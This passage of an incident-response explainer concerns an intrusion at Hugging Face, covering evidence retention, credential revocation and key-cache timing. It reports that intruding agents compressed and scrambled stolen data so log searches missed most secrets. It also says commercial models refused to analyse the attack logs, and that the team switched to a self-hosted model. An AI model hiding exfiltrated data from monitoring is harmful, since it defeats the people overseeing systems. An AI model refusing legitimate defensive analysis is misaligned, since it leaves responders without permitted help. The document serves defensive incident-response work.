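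Short-lived runtimes make evidence harder to preserve. The coding agent's sandbox disappears a minute after its container exits, so there may be nothing left to copy by the time an alert arrives. The company then depends on records from outside the runtime, such as the broker's list of requests, the mirror's list of downloads and the node's list of connections. It should keep these for months because an intrusion can take weeks to detect.

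A search of the logs may miss some stolen credentials. The agents at Hugging Face compressed and scrambled the data they sent out, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, according to noze. The company should therefore revoke every credential the intruder could have reached, even those with no sign of theft.

Signing keys take longer to revoke than tokens do, because services that check tokens usually keep a copy of the issuer's public keys and refresh it only periodically. If the company withdraws a stolen key at 12:00, a service that refreshes its copy every six hours and last did so at 11:00 will accept newly forged tokens until 17:00 unless somebody makes it refresh sooner. trackr.live suspects that most companies have never written down these refresh intervals, so it is best to collect them before an incident.

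Responders also need tools that will work during an incident. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A team that plans to use a model for this work should test it on sample attack logs beforehand.
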